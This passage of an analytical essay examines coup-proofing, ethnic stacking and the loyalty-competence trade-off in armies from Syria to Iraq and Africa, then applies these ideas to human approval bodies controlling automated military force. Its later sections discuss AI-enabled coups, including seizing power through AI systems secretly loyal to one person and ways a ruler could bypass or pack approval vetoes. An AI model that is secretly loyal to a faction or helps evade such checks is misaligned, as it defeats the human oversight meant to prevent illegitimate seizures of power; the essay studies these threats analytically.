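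Bahrain's government also asked less of its forces than Syria's did. An official commission of inquiry in Bahrain counted 35 deaths connected to the events of February to April 2011. By December, the United Nations estimated that more than 5,000 people had died in Syria. Bahrain's policemen obeyed during a crackdown of several weeks, but that is weak evidence of how they would have acted in a long war.

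### The collapse of Assad's forces in 2024

In 2020, Bou Nassif described Bashar al-Assad as still firmly in power despite nearly a decade of war. Russian aircraft, Iranian officers and fighters from Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shia movement, had helped save him when his own army was running short of men. By 2020 the front lines had largely stopped moving, and the government held most of the large cities.

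On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. Aleppo, Syria's second city, fell within days, and many of its defenders withdrew or fled. The army resisted harder north of Hama, where the 25th Special Mission Forces Division, an elite formation led by the Alawite general Suheil al-Hassan, tried to stop the advance. Hama fell on 5 December. Resistance then collapsed at Homs, which links Damascus to the Alawite coast, while other rebels advanced on the capital from the south. Assad fled to Russia on 8 December.

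The Alawite-led elite units therefore behaved differently from one another. Some fought for Hama while the outcome was still open. But neither the Fourth Division nor the Republican Guard made a stand in Damascus, which they existed to protect, and no elite force set up a last line of defence around the Alawite heartland. Soldiers left their uniforms and vehicles by the road, and some two thousand crossed into Iraq. Few of these men joined the rebels, so a measure that counts only soldiers who switch sides would miss most of what happened.

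Years of inflation had left a soldier's monthly salary worth very little, and many conscripts had served far longer than they had expected. On 4 December Assad ordered a 50% rise for career soldiers, which suggests that he thought money mattered, but soldiers could count on the rise only if they expected him to stay in power. Poverty and exhaustion made the army fragile, but they can't easily explain when it collapsed, because it had been poor and tired for years and had still held its positions.

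The position of Assad's allies had changed more recently, which fits the timing much better. Hezbollah had lost its leader and many of its fighters in a war with Israel that autumn. Russia was occupied in Ukraine. Its aircraft bombed the advancing rebels, but it sent no force large enough to stop them. Iran began to withdraw its personnel as the rebels approached Damascus. These allies had supplied air power and some of the most reliable infantry, so their absence reduced the army's chance of winning as well as its confidence.

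Soldiers' belief that the regime was lost best explains how quickly it fell in the last days. After Aleppo fell, each garrison had reason to expect the next one to give way, and a soldier who expected to be alone at his post the next morning had little reason to stay. Soldiers around Damascus had hardly been tested when the defence collapsed. Assad left without telling most of the people around him, and the army command told its officers that his rule was over. The final hours are weak evidence that soldiers refused orders, because some had no orders left to disobey.

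These explanations are compatible, since bad pay weakened the army, the loss of allied support made defeat likely, and the remaining soldiers learned from news of each defeat what to expect. One case isn't enough to determine how much each factor contributed. If Russia had sent ground troops in the first week, the same underpaid men might have held Hama.

Fear of revenge explains these events poorly. It should have been strongest when the rebels were approaching Alawite areas, yet most Alawite soldiers stopped fighting before the rebel victory was complete. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had tried to reduce that fear by promising that minorities would be safe, and some Alawites may have believed the promise. But they had good reason to fear a rebel victory. In March 2025, after armed Assad loyalists attacked the new government's forces on the coast, pro-government fighters massacred Alawite civilians.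 United Nations investigators put the number of dead in that violence at about 1,400, most of them civilians.

### Repressing for a ruler and falling with him

Many of the forces that disappeared in December 2024 belonged to formations that had fired on protesters in 2011 and fought for Assad through years of civil war. Their willingness to repress protesters therefore did not mean they would keep defending him when his government was about to fall. Soldiers who have no sympathy for a crowd can still consider whether the man giving the orders will soon lose power. The individual soldiers had changed in thirteen years, and the opponents in 2024 were armed rebels rather than demonstrators. But it is hard to attribute the difference to a new sympathy for the opposition, since so few of the soldiers joined it.

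The word "unconditional" in Alsaadi's title is therefore too strong for Syria. The finding on survival can still stand, because the regime, which Alsaadi dates to 1963, lasted 61 years and fell after the period the data cover. Alawite officers may have preferred Alawite rule until the end but been unwilling to die for a president who could no longer provide it.

Soldiers can also abandon a ruler while they still have the means to repress. Allen, reviewing research on ethnic stacking in general, does cite evidence that it protects regimes against coups. In Sudan, Omar al-Bashir's security forces repeatedly killed protesters during his thirty years in power. But in April 2019, after months of demonstrations and while a huge crowd camped outside the military headquarters, his own generals removed him. They included the commander of the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force recruited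 largely from Arab groups in Darfur, which Bashir had built up partly to protect himself from the army. Less than two months later, with Bashir in prison and the generals in charge, security forces led by the RSF cleared the protest camp and killed more than a hundred people.

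## What choosing for loyalty costs the ruler

The generals who removed Omar al-Bashir owed him their careers. Even when such men stay loyal, a ruler who chooses them for loyalty gets less able commanders and makes enemies of the officers he passes over.

A ruler loses some ability simply by recruiting from one community. If talent is equally common in every community, about 88 of the best 100 officer candidates in Syria will come from outside the Alawite minority, which makes up about 12% of the population. A ruler who recruits only Alawites has to replace those 88 with weaker candidates. He might also prefer a mediocre subordinate to an able one even when both come from his own village, because the most able subordinates may also be the most dangerous. Political scientists call this problem the loyalty-competence trade-off.

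### Why an insecure ruler might want a mediocre adviser

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin set out the problem mathematically in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which Gehlbach, a political scientist, calls the first model of the trade-off in autocracies. A ruler employs an adviser, the vizier, to protect him from an enemy. The model makes several assumptions:

- The enemy may be strong or weak, and the ruler can't tell which.
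- The vizier has private information about the enemy's strength. Competence means that this information is accurate.
- The vizier can defend the ruler or betray him. Betrayal pays if the enemy wins, but if the enemy loses, the ruler punishes the traitor.
- The ruler knows how competent a vizier is when he hires him.

A traitor's main worry is backing a loser. An able vizier can better judge when the enemy is strong enough to win, so he can choose a safe moment to change sides. Betrayal is riskier for a vizier who can't trust his own judgment, so he is more likely to stay loyal even if he is just as greedy.

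A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a loyal vizier earns 1 and that his help is always enough to save the ruler. A vizier who betrays the ruler to a strong enemy gets 3, while one who backs a weak enemy faces execution, which counts as −5. If p is the probability he puts on the enemy being strong, he betrays the ruler when

3p − 5(1 − p) > 1, or p > 0.75.

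Suppose that strong and weak enemies are equally common. A vizier whose judgments are right 70% of the time will put p at 0.7 when he concludes that the enemy is strong, so he stays loyal. One who is right 90% of the time will put it at 0.9 and change sides. He reaches that conclusion half the time and is right in 90% of those cases, so the ruler falls 45% of the time. To keep the able vizier loyal, the ruler would have to pay him more than 2.2 (3 × 0.9 − 5 × 0.1), over twice the original wage.

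The ruler's position determines how much competence he can safely allow. The table keeps the wage at 1 and varies the chance that the enemy is strong.

| Chance that the enemy is strong | Highest accuracy at which a vizier stays loyal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 96% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 70% | 56% |

A secure ruler can employ almost anyone, but the ruler in the last row needs a vizier whose judgment is barely better than chance. He still wouldn't want a complete fool, because a vizier who can't recognize a weak enemy will waste money and men defending against one.

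Higher pay is a limited remedy. Subordinates know that a ruler who promises a reward for loyalty can break the promise once the danger has passed, and that he can punish a traitor only if he survives the betrayal.

None of these numbers is a forecast. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the model's two creators calls it a "toy model", meaning one that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise estimates.

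The definition of competence is also narrow. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, question a model in which a competent vizier is better at assessing the enemy but no better at defeating him. If an incompetent general makes defeat more likely, the ruler has much less reason to want one. They add that competence costs the ruler nothing, whereas tanks and ammunition are expensive, so a ruler worried about his army's strength should hire good officers and give them fewer resources. They cite the fate of Saddam Hussein's senior officers after the war with Iran as evidence. This argument assumes that the ruler can get competent officers without extra pay or risk. He can't if his best candidates all come from groups he distrusts, or if able men demand higher pay to stay loyal, as in Egorov and Sonin's model.

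Able subordinates may also be less loyal because they have better prospects elsewhere. Zakharov (2016) models this idea in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, where a subordinate's loyalty affects the dictator's chance of survival. A skilled engineer or artillery officer can hope that the next government will need him, but a man appointed because he is the president's cousin cannot. This explanation does not depend on secret information about the enemy, so it could apply to many more posts than a vizier's.

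### The price on the battlefield

Rulers who fear coups may also keep their best equipment away from the front, as Hafez al-Assad did with his new T-72 tanks in the 1980s. Quinlivan notes that before the October 1973 war, Syria had also modernized its rear units first. The T-62 was then Syria's newest tank, but the infantry divisions that opened the attack on Israeli positions in the Golan Heights relied mainly on older T-54s and T-55s.

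This allocation doesn't prove that fear of a coup weakened the attack. Soviet doctrine, which Syria followed, used infantry divisions to break through and kept armoured divisions in reserve to exploit the gap, so a general who didn't fear a coup might also have held back his newest tanks. The allocation in the 1980s is better evidence, because giving the best tanks to a force that guards government buildings has no such military explanation.

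Equipment is easier to trace than skill, and scholars disagree about whether rulers who fear coups suppress skill at all. Quinlivan thought that they encourage technical expertise, partly because well-trained officers understand how risky a coup would be. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, argues that they often do the opposite, because the skills that win conventional wars also help officers seize a capital. She compares armies in four areas:

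| Area | Preparing for conventional war | Preventing coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | By merit, with dismissal for poor performance | Demotion or punishment of capable officers |
| Training | Frequent and realistic, in small and large units | Restricted exercises |
| Command | Decentralized, with one commander for each unit | Centralized and convoluted |
| Information | Shared between units and with political leaders | Blocked, even in wartime |

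The practices in the last column make sense to a ruler who fears a coup. A large exercise puts thousands of armed men on the move under one general, and two brigade commanders who talk freely about artillery can also discuss overthrowing the president.

Quinlivan and Talmadge may be describing different kinds of skill. A ruler can send officers to a staff college, where they learn how much force an operation requires, and then forbid them to practise together. These officers will know enough to be afraid of attempting a coup, but their brigades will be bad at fighting as a team.

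Talmadge compares North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975 as a plausibility probe, a first check on whether her theory deserves fuller testing. South Vietnam faced a dangerous enemy and had strong military reasons to build the best army it could, but its rulers feared their own officers and organized the army to prevent a coup. North Vietnam's Communist Party also interfered heavily in its army, but was secure enough to let it train and promote officers for war. Political interference alone therefore can't explain a weak army. Talmadge puts more weight on the strength of a regime's institutions and its history of conflict with the military, which she uses to judge the risk of a coup before looking at how the army behaves.

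Iraq allows a comparison within one country, under one ruler. Iraqi forces fought poorly for most of the war with Iran, despite their superior equipment, and then improved. In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (2013), Talmadge attributes this shift to a change in how Saddam ran part of his military. In February 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, which controls Iraq's access to the Persian Gulf. As the danger from Iran grew, Saddam relaxed some of his precautions against coups. He rewarded competence, allowed realistic training and gave commanders more freedom. The expanded Republican Guard benefited most. In April 1988, after careful rehearsals, Iraqi forces retook Faw in about two days.

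The timing supports Talmadge's argument, but Iraq changed other things too. According to Quinlivan, when Iraq decided to expand the Guard at a meeting in March 1987, it also decided to step up gas attacks and attacks on oil tankers. Iran was also running short of money, weapons and volunteers by 1988. Better officers probably helped Iraq coordinate its final offensives, but we can't tell from the victories how much the officers contributed.

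Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, argue that coup-proofing damages soldiers' leadership and initiative and makes it harder to coordinate different units. They find that a country fights worse the more it coup-proofs relative to its opponent. If both armies are equally coup-proofed, their weaknesses may cancel out. However, interstate wars were rare in those years, and several were between Israel and Arab states, so a few armies can heavily influence the estimate.

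In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, Narang and Talmadge use new data and find that states that coup-proof, or whose armies have a large role in internal politics or security, appear substantially less likely to win interstate wars, even after accounting for regime type and material strength. Both studies cover only wars that governments fought. Powell found in his doctoral dissertation that coup-proofing makes leaders less likely to start disputes with other states. If these leaders avoid wars they would lose, their armies may be weaker than the recorded wars suggest.

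*Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that leaders who have coup-proofed their militaries compensate for the resulting weakness by seeking alliances and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Saddam's gas attacks and Assad's reliance on Russian aircraft both fit this pattern. Both substitutes have drawbacks, and an ally can leave, but a ruler who has either can tolerate worse generals.

### Officers who strike before they are removed

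Excluding people from an army creates a different danger, because they may fight to keep their places. In *Statistical Tests*, a chapter of *When Soldiers Rebel*, Harkness (2018) studied this in Africa using original data on military history and ethnic manipulation from archives on three continents and published accounts. Countries that built ethnic armies when the officer corps was already diverse had nearly four times as many coup attempts as others.

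Her argument depends on the existing diversity. A new president who inherits an officer corps from his own region can keep recruiting there without dismissing anyone. If a president in a neighbouring country inherits a mixed corps and starts promoting only his kinsmen, the other officers can see that their careers will suffer. They still command troops and have access to the armoury, but they will be weaker next year. A coup that seemed reckless under the old promotion rules may now seem safer than waiting.

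In Uganda, Milton Obote put Idi Amin in command of the army, then came to fear him, demoted him and relied increasingly on soldiers from other groups. Amin and his supporters seized power in January 1971 while Obote was at a summit in Singapore. Amin may have wanted the presidency anyway, but the demotion gave him a reason to act while he still had followers in the army.

The fourfold figure is large, but it comes from a small number of countries, since Africa has only about fifty states. The ruler's earlier fears may also explain part of it, as in other research on stacking. Harkness's condition that the officer corps was diverse when the stacking began partly addresses this problem, because diversity would matter less if fear alone explained the coup attempts.

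Her result and the longer average tenures of African leaders who stacked their forces can both be true if most of the danger comes while the ruler is replacing officers. A president who survives those years has an army of his own people, and his long rule raises the average. De Bruin similarly found that coup attempts rise in the year after a ruler creates a new security force.

Dismantling an ethnic army is dangerous for a similar reason, though the threatened officers now belong to the favoured group. Harkness found that the likelihood of a coup rose from under 25% to 66% when elections brought to power leaders who didn't share the identity of the ethnic army they had inherited. In Burundi, where Tutsi dominated the army, voters elected Melchior Ndadaye as the first Hutu president in June 1993. Tutsi soldiers murdered him in a coup attempt that October, and the civil war that followed lasted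 more than a decade. Stacking an army can therefore endanger an elected government long after the ruler who began it has gone.

### Trading coups for civil wars

A ruler has no safe choice if building an ethnic army can provoke a coup and leaving rivals in government can allow one. Philip Roessler argues in *The Enemy Within* (2011) that many African rulers have responded by trading the risk of a coup for the risk of a rebellion. Rivals inside the government have troops, offices near the palace and knowledge of the president's movements, so expelling them makes a coup much harder. But they and the communities they represent may then rebel.

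A rebellion is usually a smaller immediate threat to a president than a coup. Plotters in the capital can capture him overnight, while rebels in a distant province have to recruit men, find weapons and fight their way to him, which may take years. A president who reduces the risk of a coup can therefore improve his own prospects even if he makes a civil war more likely. The people who live where the war is fought suffer most of the harm.

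Roessler traces the problem to distrust between men who seized power together. Each side could overthrow the other, and neither can prove that it never will. So each has reason to act first, even if both would prefer to keep sharing power.

He tested the argument with data on which ethnic groups had a share in the central governments of sub-Saharan Africa. Excluded groups were less likely to carry out coups and more likely to rebel. Rulers were especially likely to expel the groups whose leaders had helped them take power. Once expelled, these former allies and their communities were more likely to rebel than when they had shared power.

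A simple before-and-after comparison probably exaggerates the effect of expulsion. Presidents expel allies when relations have already broken down, and some of those allies would have taken up arms even if they had kept their ministries. But the pattern is hard to explain by grievance alone, since groups that have never held power have grievances too. Former allies also have commanders, weapons and experience of fighting together.

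In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, Laurent-Désiré Kabila captured the capital in May 1997 with the help of Rwandan troops and Congolese Tutsi. He soon feared that they would replace him, and in late July 1998 he ordered the Rwandan forces to leave. Within days, units in the east mutinied with Rwanda's support, starting a war that drew in several other countries. Kabila held the capital with help from Angola and Zimbabwe but lost control of much of the country, and one of his bodyguards shot him dead in 2001.

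Coup-proofing can also lead to civil war by leaving the state less able to stop a rebellion early. In his dissertation, Powell found that authoritarian leaders were more likely to face an insurgency when extensive counterbalancing coincided with a high risk of a coup. In a later article, he argues that the danger is greatest when fear of a coup makes a leader reluctant to send his protective forces away from the capital. A leader who still fears a coup will keep his best division beside the palace instead of sending it to the border, which gives the rebels time to organize.

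Causation may also run from civil war to coups. Sudduth's *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* therefore treats the effect of civil war threats on coups as a separate subject. A ruler who expands his army to fight a rebellion gives more officers the means to overthrow him, though the rebellion may keep them loyal.

### Whether a grave threat makes soldiers loyal

That ruler faces what scholars call the guardianship dilemma, in which an army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. McMahon and Slantchev argue that an outside threat can also deter a coup, because a general who seizes power inherits the enemy and gains little if that enemy is likely to defeat him. They say this is overlooked by the usual view, which holds that a greater threat worsens the dilemma because the ruler has to build a stronger army.

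Their model gives the general a choice between loyalty and a coup. Let m be the resources of his army, measured against the ruler's own defences, which count as 1. Let T be the strength of the outside threat, which can be foreign or domestic. For a general of average competence, the chances of success are

s = m ÷ (m + 1) for the coup, and v = m ÷ (m + T) against the threat.

A loyal general enjoys a benefit b if he defeats the threat and nothing if he loses. A general who attempts a coup pays a cost c, and he gets the full benefit of ruling, 1, only if he wins both the coup and the war that follows. He therefore stages a coup if

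s × v − c > b × v, or v × (s − b) > c.

A larger T reduces v, which makes the coup less attractive. With invented values of 0.4 for b and 0.1 for c, the formula gives the largest army the ruler can safely provide.

| Outside threat (T) | Largest army that stays loyal (m) | Chance of defeating the threat (v) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 57% |
| 4 | 2.2 | 35% |
| 16 | 4.9 | 23% |

The ruler can safely give his general more as the threat grows, but not enough to keep up with it. McMahon and Slantchev likewise conclude that a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always secure his army's loyalty, though doing so sometimes makes the army less effective.

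Choosing a general from a favoured group eases the problem. If the general's benefit under the current ruler is 0.8 instead of 0.4, he stays loyal with an army of more than 25 against the largest threat in the table, and his chance of winning rises to about 61%. In this model, stacking makes the state stronger if the favoured group can supply an equally able general.

The dilemma returns when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. Suppose the ruler believes that the threat, T, is 16 and provides an army of 4.8, but the general has learned that T is only 1. The general has about an 83% chance of winning each contest, so a coup is well worth attempting. If the ruler instead prepares for a small threat and faces a large one, the army stays loyal but is far too weak. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about outside threats, rather than the need to meet them,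 raises the risk of disloyalty.

Some evidence fits their argument. *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani, 2016) found that the risk of a coup declines during prolonged wars between states. The paper's explanation is that war closes off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups. An officer at the front has little opportunity to conspire in the capital, whatever he thinks of the enemy, so the result doesn't show that generals reason as the model assumes. South Vietnam is also hard to reconcile with the model. Its officers staged repeated coups in the 1960s while the war against the communists was getting worse, although American support may have persuaded them that a new government would survive.

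Jack Paine replies in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) that soldiers can also be disloyal by letting the regime fall without trying to replace it. Competent armies often survive a change of government intact because the new rulers need them, so their officers have less reason to fight for the old ruler. Paine argues that a ruler facing a popular uprising may gain little from a competent army, because it may not fight for him.

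With the numbers above, a loyal general with the largest safe army can expect a benefit of 0.23 (0.4 × 0.57) when T is 1, but only 0.09 when T is 16. He will prefer to stand aside if the next government would leave him with more than that, even in a reduced post. An increase in the threat therefore makes a coup less attractive to him but also makes him more tempted to do nothing.

Whether a ruler can safely choose for ability over loyalty depends largely on what the ruler's opponents would do to the army. Paine expects that it is safe when the opponent is a radical movement that would destroy the soldiers along with the regime, because they will fight it. Soldiers can misjudge this threat. Iran's army declared itself neutral in February 1979, as the revolution was winning, and the new authorities then executed many of its senior officers. McMahon and Slantchev's argument is therefore more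 convincing for wars in which an enemy would kill or dismiss the officers if it won than for uprisings, where the crowd may be asking the generals to change sides.

### When the costs are high

A ruler loses more by choosing less able men when their work is harder. Retaking Faw required artillery, engineers and infantry to act together against an enemy who could exploit every mistake. Clearing unarmed protesters from a roundabout takes some discipline but much less skill, so loyalists of ordinary ability may be quite adequate for that but a poor choice for an operation like Faw. The danger Egorov and Sonin describe, that an able subordinate will betray the ruler, arises only where judging the ruler's chances well helps the subordinate profit from betrayal.

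The danger of resentment depends on what the excluded people can do about it. The threatened officers Harkness describes still commanded soldiers, and the expelled allies Roessler describes had fought a war together. In May 2003 the American-led administration in Iraq dissolved the old army, and hundreds of thousands of trained men lost their jobs. Many had weapons at home and could contact old comrades, and some of the officers later helped organize the insurgency. A ruler can reduce this danger by acting before his rivals are ready, as the Syrian Baathists did in 1963 when they secured the main fighting units before expelling their allies. He has even less to fear from excluding people who never had troops, weapons or a network of their own, however bitter they are.

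## From stacked armies to packed approval seats: the argument and its weak points

A lawyer or diplomat whom a ruler passes over for an approval seat is unlikely to command a tank brigade. This is one reason to think that packing an approval body would be easier for him than stacking an army. The full argument has five premises:

1. Automated force acts only if the approvers consent.
2. The approvers are few.
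3. The ruler's inner circle can fill all their seats.
4. Members of that circle refuse less often than other people would.
5. The people left out have no weapons with which to object.

If all five hold, packing has smaller drawbacks for the ruler than stacking, because he gives up less ability and the enemies he makes are less dangerous. He can also exclude every outsider from an approval body, whereas Saddam Hussein and the Assads always had to arm some men they distrusted.

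### Does force wait for consent?

American rules require "appropriate" human judgment but don't require anyone to approve each strike, and some armies already operate without such approval. According to Palladium's *War by Other Means*, Russia and Ukraine have both fielded fully autonomous drones, which have killed soldiers. The speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the American targeting doctrine of April 2026, as described by NDTV. Such a force would have no approval seats for a leader to fill with loyalists.

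An approval rule can also cover less than it seems to. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If a law requires approval only for autonomous weapons, a ministry can avoid it by classifying a new drone as something else. A broad order has much the same effect. Three officials who sign an order to restore calm in the capital may never be asked to approve any of the hundred attacks that follow.

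Even a clear veto may fail if its holder can't enforce it. A soldier who refuses to fire still has his rifle, and anyone who wants to punish him has to take that into account, whereas an approver can only withhold a signature. If the approval rule exists only on paper, the ruler can telephone the drone operators and tell them to go ahead without it.

A technical lock would be harder to bypass. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a Duck of Minerva blog post by autonomous weapons researcher Heather Roff, discusses why authoritarian rulers would want such weapons for use at home. A reader's comment beneath it suggests using cryptography to regulate the commands that automated forces receive. For example, a drone might act on an order only if the order carried three approvers' digital signatures. The ruler would then have to steal the keys, threaten their holders or get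 engineers to rewrite the software. All of these take time, and most bring more people into the secret.

The argument therefore applies only to states where the veto binds the ruler and he still chooses who holds it. He has no need to pack the seats if the veto doesn't bind him, and he can't pack them if he doesn't control the appointments. It is not known whether any state will automate its forces on those terms, or whether the first premise is true.

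### Three hundred approvers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for Forethought, an institute that studies AI strategy, recommends something close to an approval body. It calls for military command structures in which no individual can control enough AI systems to stage a coup. Orders would either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several high-ranking ones, possibly with judges able to veto them. Any state has few high-ranking officials, but approving orders at night would also require deputies and shifts.

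An illustration with invented numbers gives a sense of scale. Suppose a state has twenty approval bodies, each responsible for a twentieth of its automated force. Each has three seats, and all three holders must consent. Five people take turns in each seat, so somebody is always on duty. The state then needs

20 × 3 × 5 = 300 approvers.

If each body takes ten minutes over a request, the twenty can together decide 2,880 requests a day, or one every thirty seconds. That is probably enough to put down unrest. It might not be enough for a large war, but commanders who found approval too slow would be more likely to ask for broader orders than for thousands of extra approvers. So there would plausibly be few approvers, although the number depends on how a state designs the system.

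Saddam Hussein's tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, shows whether an inner circle could fill 300 posts. Quinlivan puts the tribe at 0.1% of Iraqis. The United Nations' *Press Briefing on Iraq Demographics* gives an official Iraqi estimate of some 22 million people in 1997. Men aged 20 to 39 made up 13.9% of the population, so the tribe had about

22,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.139 ≈ 3,060

men of that age. A table from the FAO, the United Nations' food agency, puts the population at 21.2 million in 1997 and 22.3 million in 1999, which gives 2,940 and 3,100 men. The tribe's share is the less certain figure, because it has only one decimal place. If the true share was anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, the tribe had between about 1,500 and 4,600 such men. None of these totals would fill the lower ranks of a division, which take about 10,000, but even the smallest is five times the roster of 300.

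Quinlivan observes that a state's central administration might need only small numbers of people, while security organizations and military units need many more. An approval roster is closer in size to the administration. The ruler can also fill it with people not counted as potential soldiers, such as women and sixty-year-old men, who can study a target file as well as a man of thirty.

He might not need all 300, either. If two votes out of three were enough, he would need only 200 loyalists. Or he could pack only the bodies whose drones he expected to use at home. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson argues to Filan that somebody could seize power with 10% of the AI systems secretly loyal to him, provided that the other 90% did nothing in response to a constitutional crisis. In the invented force, thirty people staff the two approval bodies that control 10% of the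 drones. A large family could supply that many people, but a plotter would also have to win over only those thirty.

Approvers would have to come from the same 3,000 kinsmen who supply the ruler's bodyguards, intelligence chiefs and guard commanders, and they would need to understand intelligence reports well enough to avoid embarrassing mistakes. If only one man in ten were suitable, the 300 approval posts would use up all of them. Even so, the evidence supports the third premise as far as numbers go. Rulers in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia kept their most sensitive posts for people close to them, and a group as small as Saddam's tribe could have filled 300 more.

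### Cousins and holdouts

Relatives who fill every seat may still be rivals. Saddam's regime survived the feuds in his family, but in an approval body, a cousin loyal to the ruler might still withhold consent to embarrass a rival who had proposed the operation. If approval must be unanimous, a single feud can keep the drones on the ground. The ruler might accept that risk because rivals are less likely to plot together, which is also why he lets several security agencies watch one another.

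A seat whose holder can stop all force is also a coup-critical post. The holder commands nobody, but in a state that has replaced most of its soldiers with drones, he can keep the palace's defences switched off while others storm it. Plotters who would once have had to defeat a guard division might need only one approver and a few dozen armed men.

Rifaat al-Assad and the guard commanders who deposed presidents in Niger and Gabon had their own troops, but someone who only approves the use of automated force would need an armed partner to stage a coup. If he and his colleagues could also launch operations, they would not need that partner. A cautious ruler would therefore let them approve orders but not give them.

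The holder of such a seat can also bargain, and he can demand more the longer it would take the ruler to replace him. Suppose that staying in power is worth 100 to the ruler and that, in a crisis, each hour of delay lowers his chance of staying by one percentage point. An approver who would take a day to replace can demand favours worth up to 24, but no more than 1 if a deputy can sign within an hour. A ruler who packs the seats therefore also needs plenty of loyal deputies. If every seat-holder must consent, each seat he adds gives one more person this bargaining power.

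If a ruler can replace greedy approvers within the hour, he can replace honest ones just as quickly, so their veto hardly binds him.

The bargaining problem weakens the third premise less than it might seem. Saddam faced a similar problem with every relative who commanded troops near Baghdad. Those relatives could have used their troops against him, whereas an approver has power only as long as his signature counts.

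### Would loyal approvers refuse less often?

The evidence for this premise comes from soldiers, such as the favoured troops who fired on crowds in Togo, Bahrain and Syria. But a soldier stands in front of the people he is about to shoot, while an approver looks at a screen. Whether approvers have relatives in the crowd matters less if none of them can make out faces.

Distance could make everyone less likely to refuse, in which case packing would prevent fewer refusals. Suppose that, face to face with a crowd, 30% of outsiders and 10% of loyalists would refuse to fire. Replacing an outsider with a loyalist then prevents 20 refusals in every 100 orders. If working from a screen halves both rates, the same replacement prevents only 10.

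An approval system's records would probably also discourage refusals. A conscript can aim over people's heads and his sergeant may never know, whereas an approver's refusal is recorded with a name and time. The comment on Roff's post makes a similar point about riot-control robots, whose operators a government could supervise more closely through digital records.

Other features of the job could make refusals more common. An approver is not under attack. He may have an hour to read the file and a legal adviser to ask, and he sees the plan for the whole city rather than a soldier's view of one street. A man who would fire in a panic might refuse to sign an order with an estimated death toll of four hundred. Research on unmanned weapons doesn't settle which effect is stronger. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) reports that existing work suggests these weapons might influence decision-makers'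 readiness to use lethal force, but the effect remains unclear.

Loyalty may also fail when the ruler looks beaten, as it did in Syria in 2024. In the interview with Filan, Davidson describes Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince them that the coup will succeed. They capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. Sometimes they call the senior commanders together and declare that everyone in the room supports the coup. When no one objects, each commander concludes that it must be true.

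An approval body may be especially open to this kind of reasoning. Its members probably see drone footage and intelligence reports that a conscript at a checkpoint never sees, so they may be among the first to know that the ruler is losing. Three people can also learn one another's views in one conversation, while thousands of soldiers have to guess, so a packed body that has approved everything for years might stop within an afternoon.

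Chosen loyalists would plausibly refuse less often than outsiders while the ruler seems secure. How much less often is unknown and can't be inferred from the figures for soldiers.

### The people outside the room

The people a ruler leaves out of an approval body are mostly officials and lawyers, who have little to fight with. In the scenario described in the comment on Roff's post, even those inside the system could be helpless. If riot-control robots needed a lot of remote supervision, the operators could work in a small number of places, where "a few armed loyalists could manage many unarmed remote operators".

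The fifth premise, that the excluded would be unarmed, is plausible once automation is complete but false for a state that has barely begun to automate and still has an ordinary army. Suppose a ruler with 200,000 soldiers starts building a drone force and gives all the approval seats to his relatives. His officers still have tanks, and they can see that the drones will take their jobs and that they will have no say over how he uses the drones. The officers in Harkness's research, who staged coups when new promotion rules threatened their careers, were in much the same position. The years before automation is complete may therefore be the most dangerous for the ruler.

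Engineers are a harder problem for the ruler because they keep their access to the weapons. Palladium's article suggests that machines may increasingly do the fighting while people recede into "maintenance, refinement, and training". A mechanic who walks out can ground a few drones, but a programmer who controls the software updates might be able to ground all of them without anyone's signature. The ruler could try to pack the engineering team as well, but skilled programmers are scarcer than people who can read a target file, so he would face the same choice between loyalty and competence that rulers face when they appoint generals.

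The companies that supply the AI can refuse too, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and the courts have since divided over that label:

- In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked it. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes a Washington Post report that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran.
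- In August, the same judge called the Pentagon's decision "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).
- On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law by two votes to one. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an Associated Press report, explains that the Pentagon can go on removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.

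Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how limited a supplier's refusal can be. The company could keep its own product out of autonomous weapons, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying a competitor's. It could also sue, and it won one of its two cases, but a company that refused a dictator would be unlikely to get a hearing in court. The use of Claude in the Iran campaign doesn't show that the Pentagon ignored Anthropic's refusal, because the company had objected only to two particular uses.

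If the approvers are few and the excluded are unarmed, packing an approval body should be cheaper than stacking an army. Roff's post uses a political science theory that leaders survive by rewarding the coalition that keeps them in power, and she argues that autonomous weapons would let a ruler stop paying much of that coalition. With a packed approval body, he would have very few people left to pay. With invented figures, a budget of $100 million gives 100,000 soldiers $1,000 each, or 300 approvers about $333,000 each. The ruler also loses less by appointing mediocre people, because an approver doesn't have to coordinate artillery and infantry under fire.

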